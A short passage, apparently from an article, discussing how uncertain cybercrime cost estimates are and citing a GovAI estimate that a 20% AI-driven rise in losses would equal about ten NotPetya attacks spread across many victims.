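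Totals for 2026 losses aren't available yet, and we may not learn much from them because estimates of cybercrime's cost are so uncertain. On GovAI's central estimate, a 20% rise in cybercrime losses caused by AI would cost about as much as ten NotPetya attacks, but it could be spread over so many victims that no single attack looked like a catastrophe.
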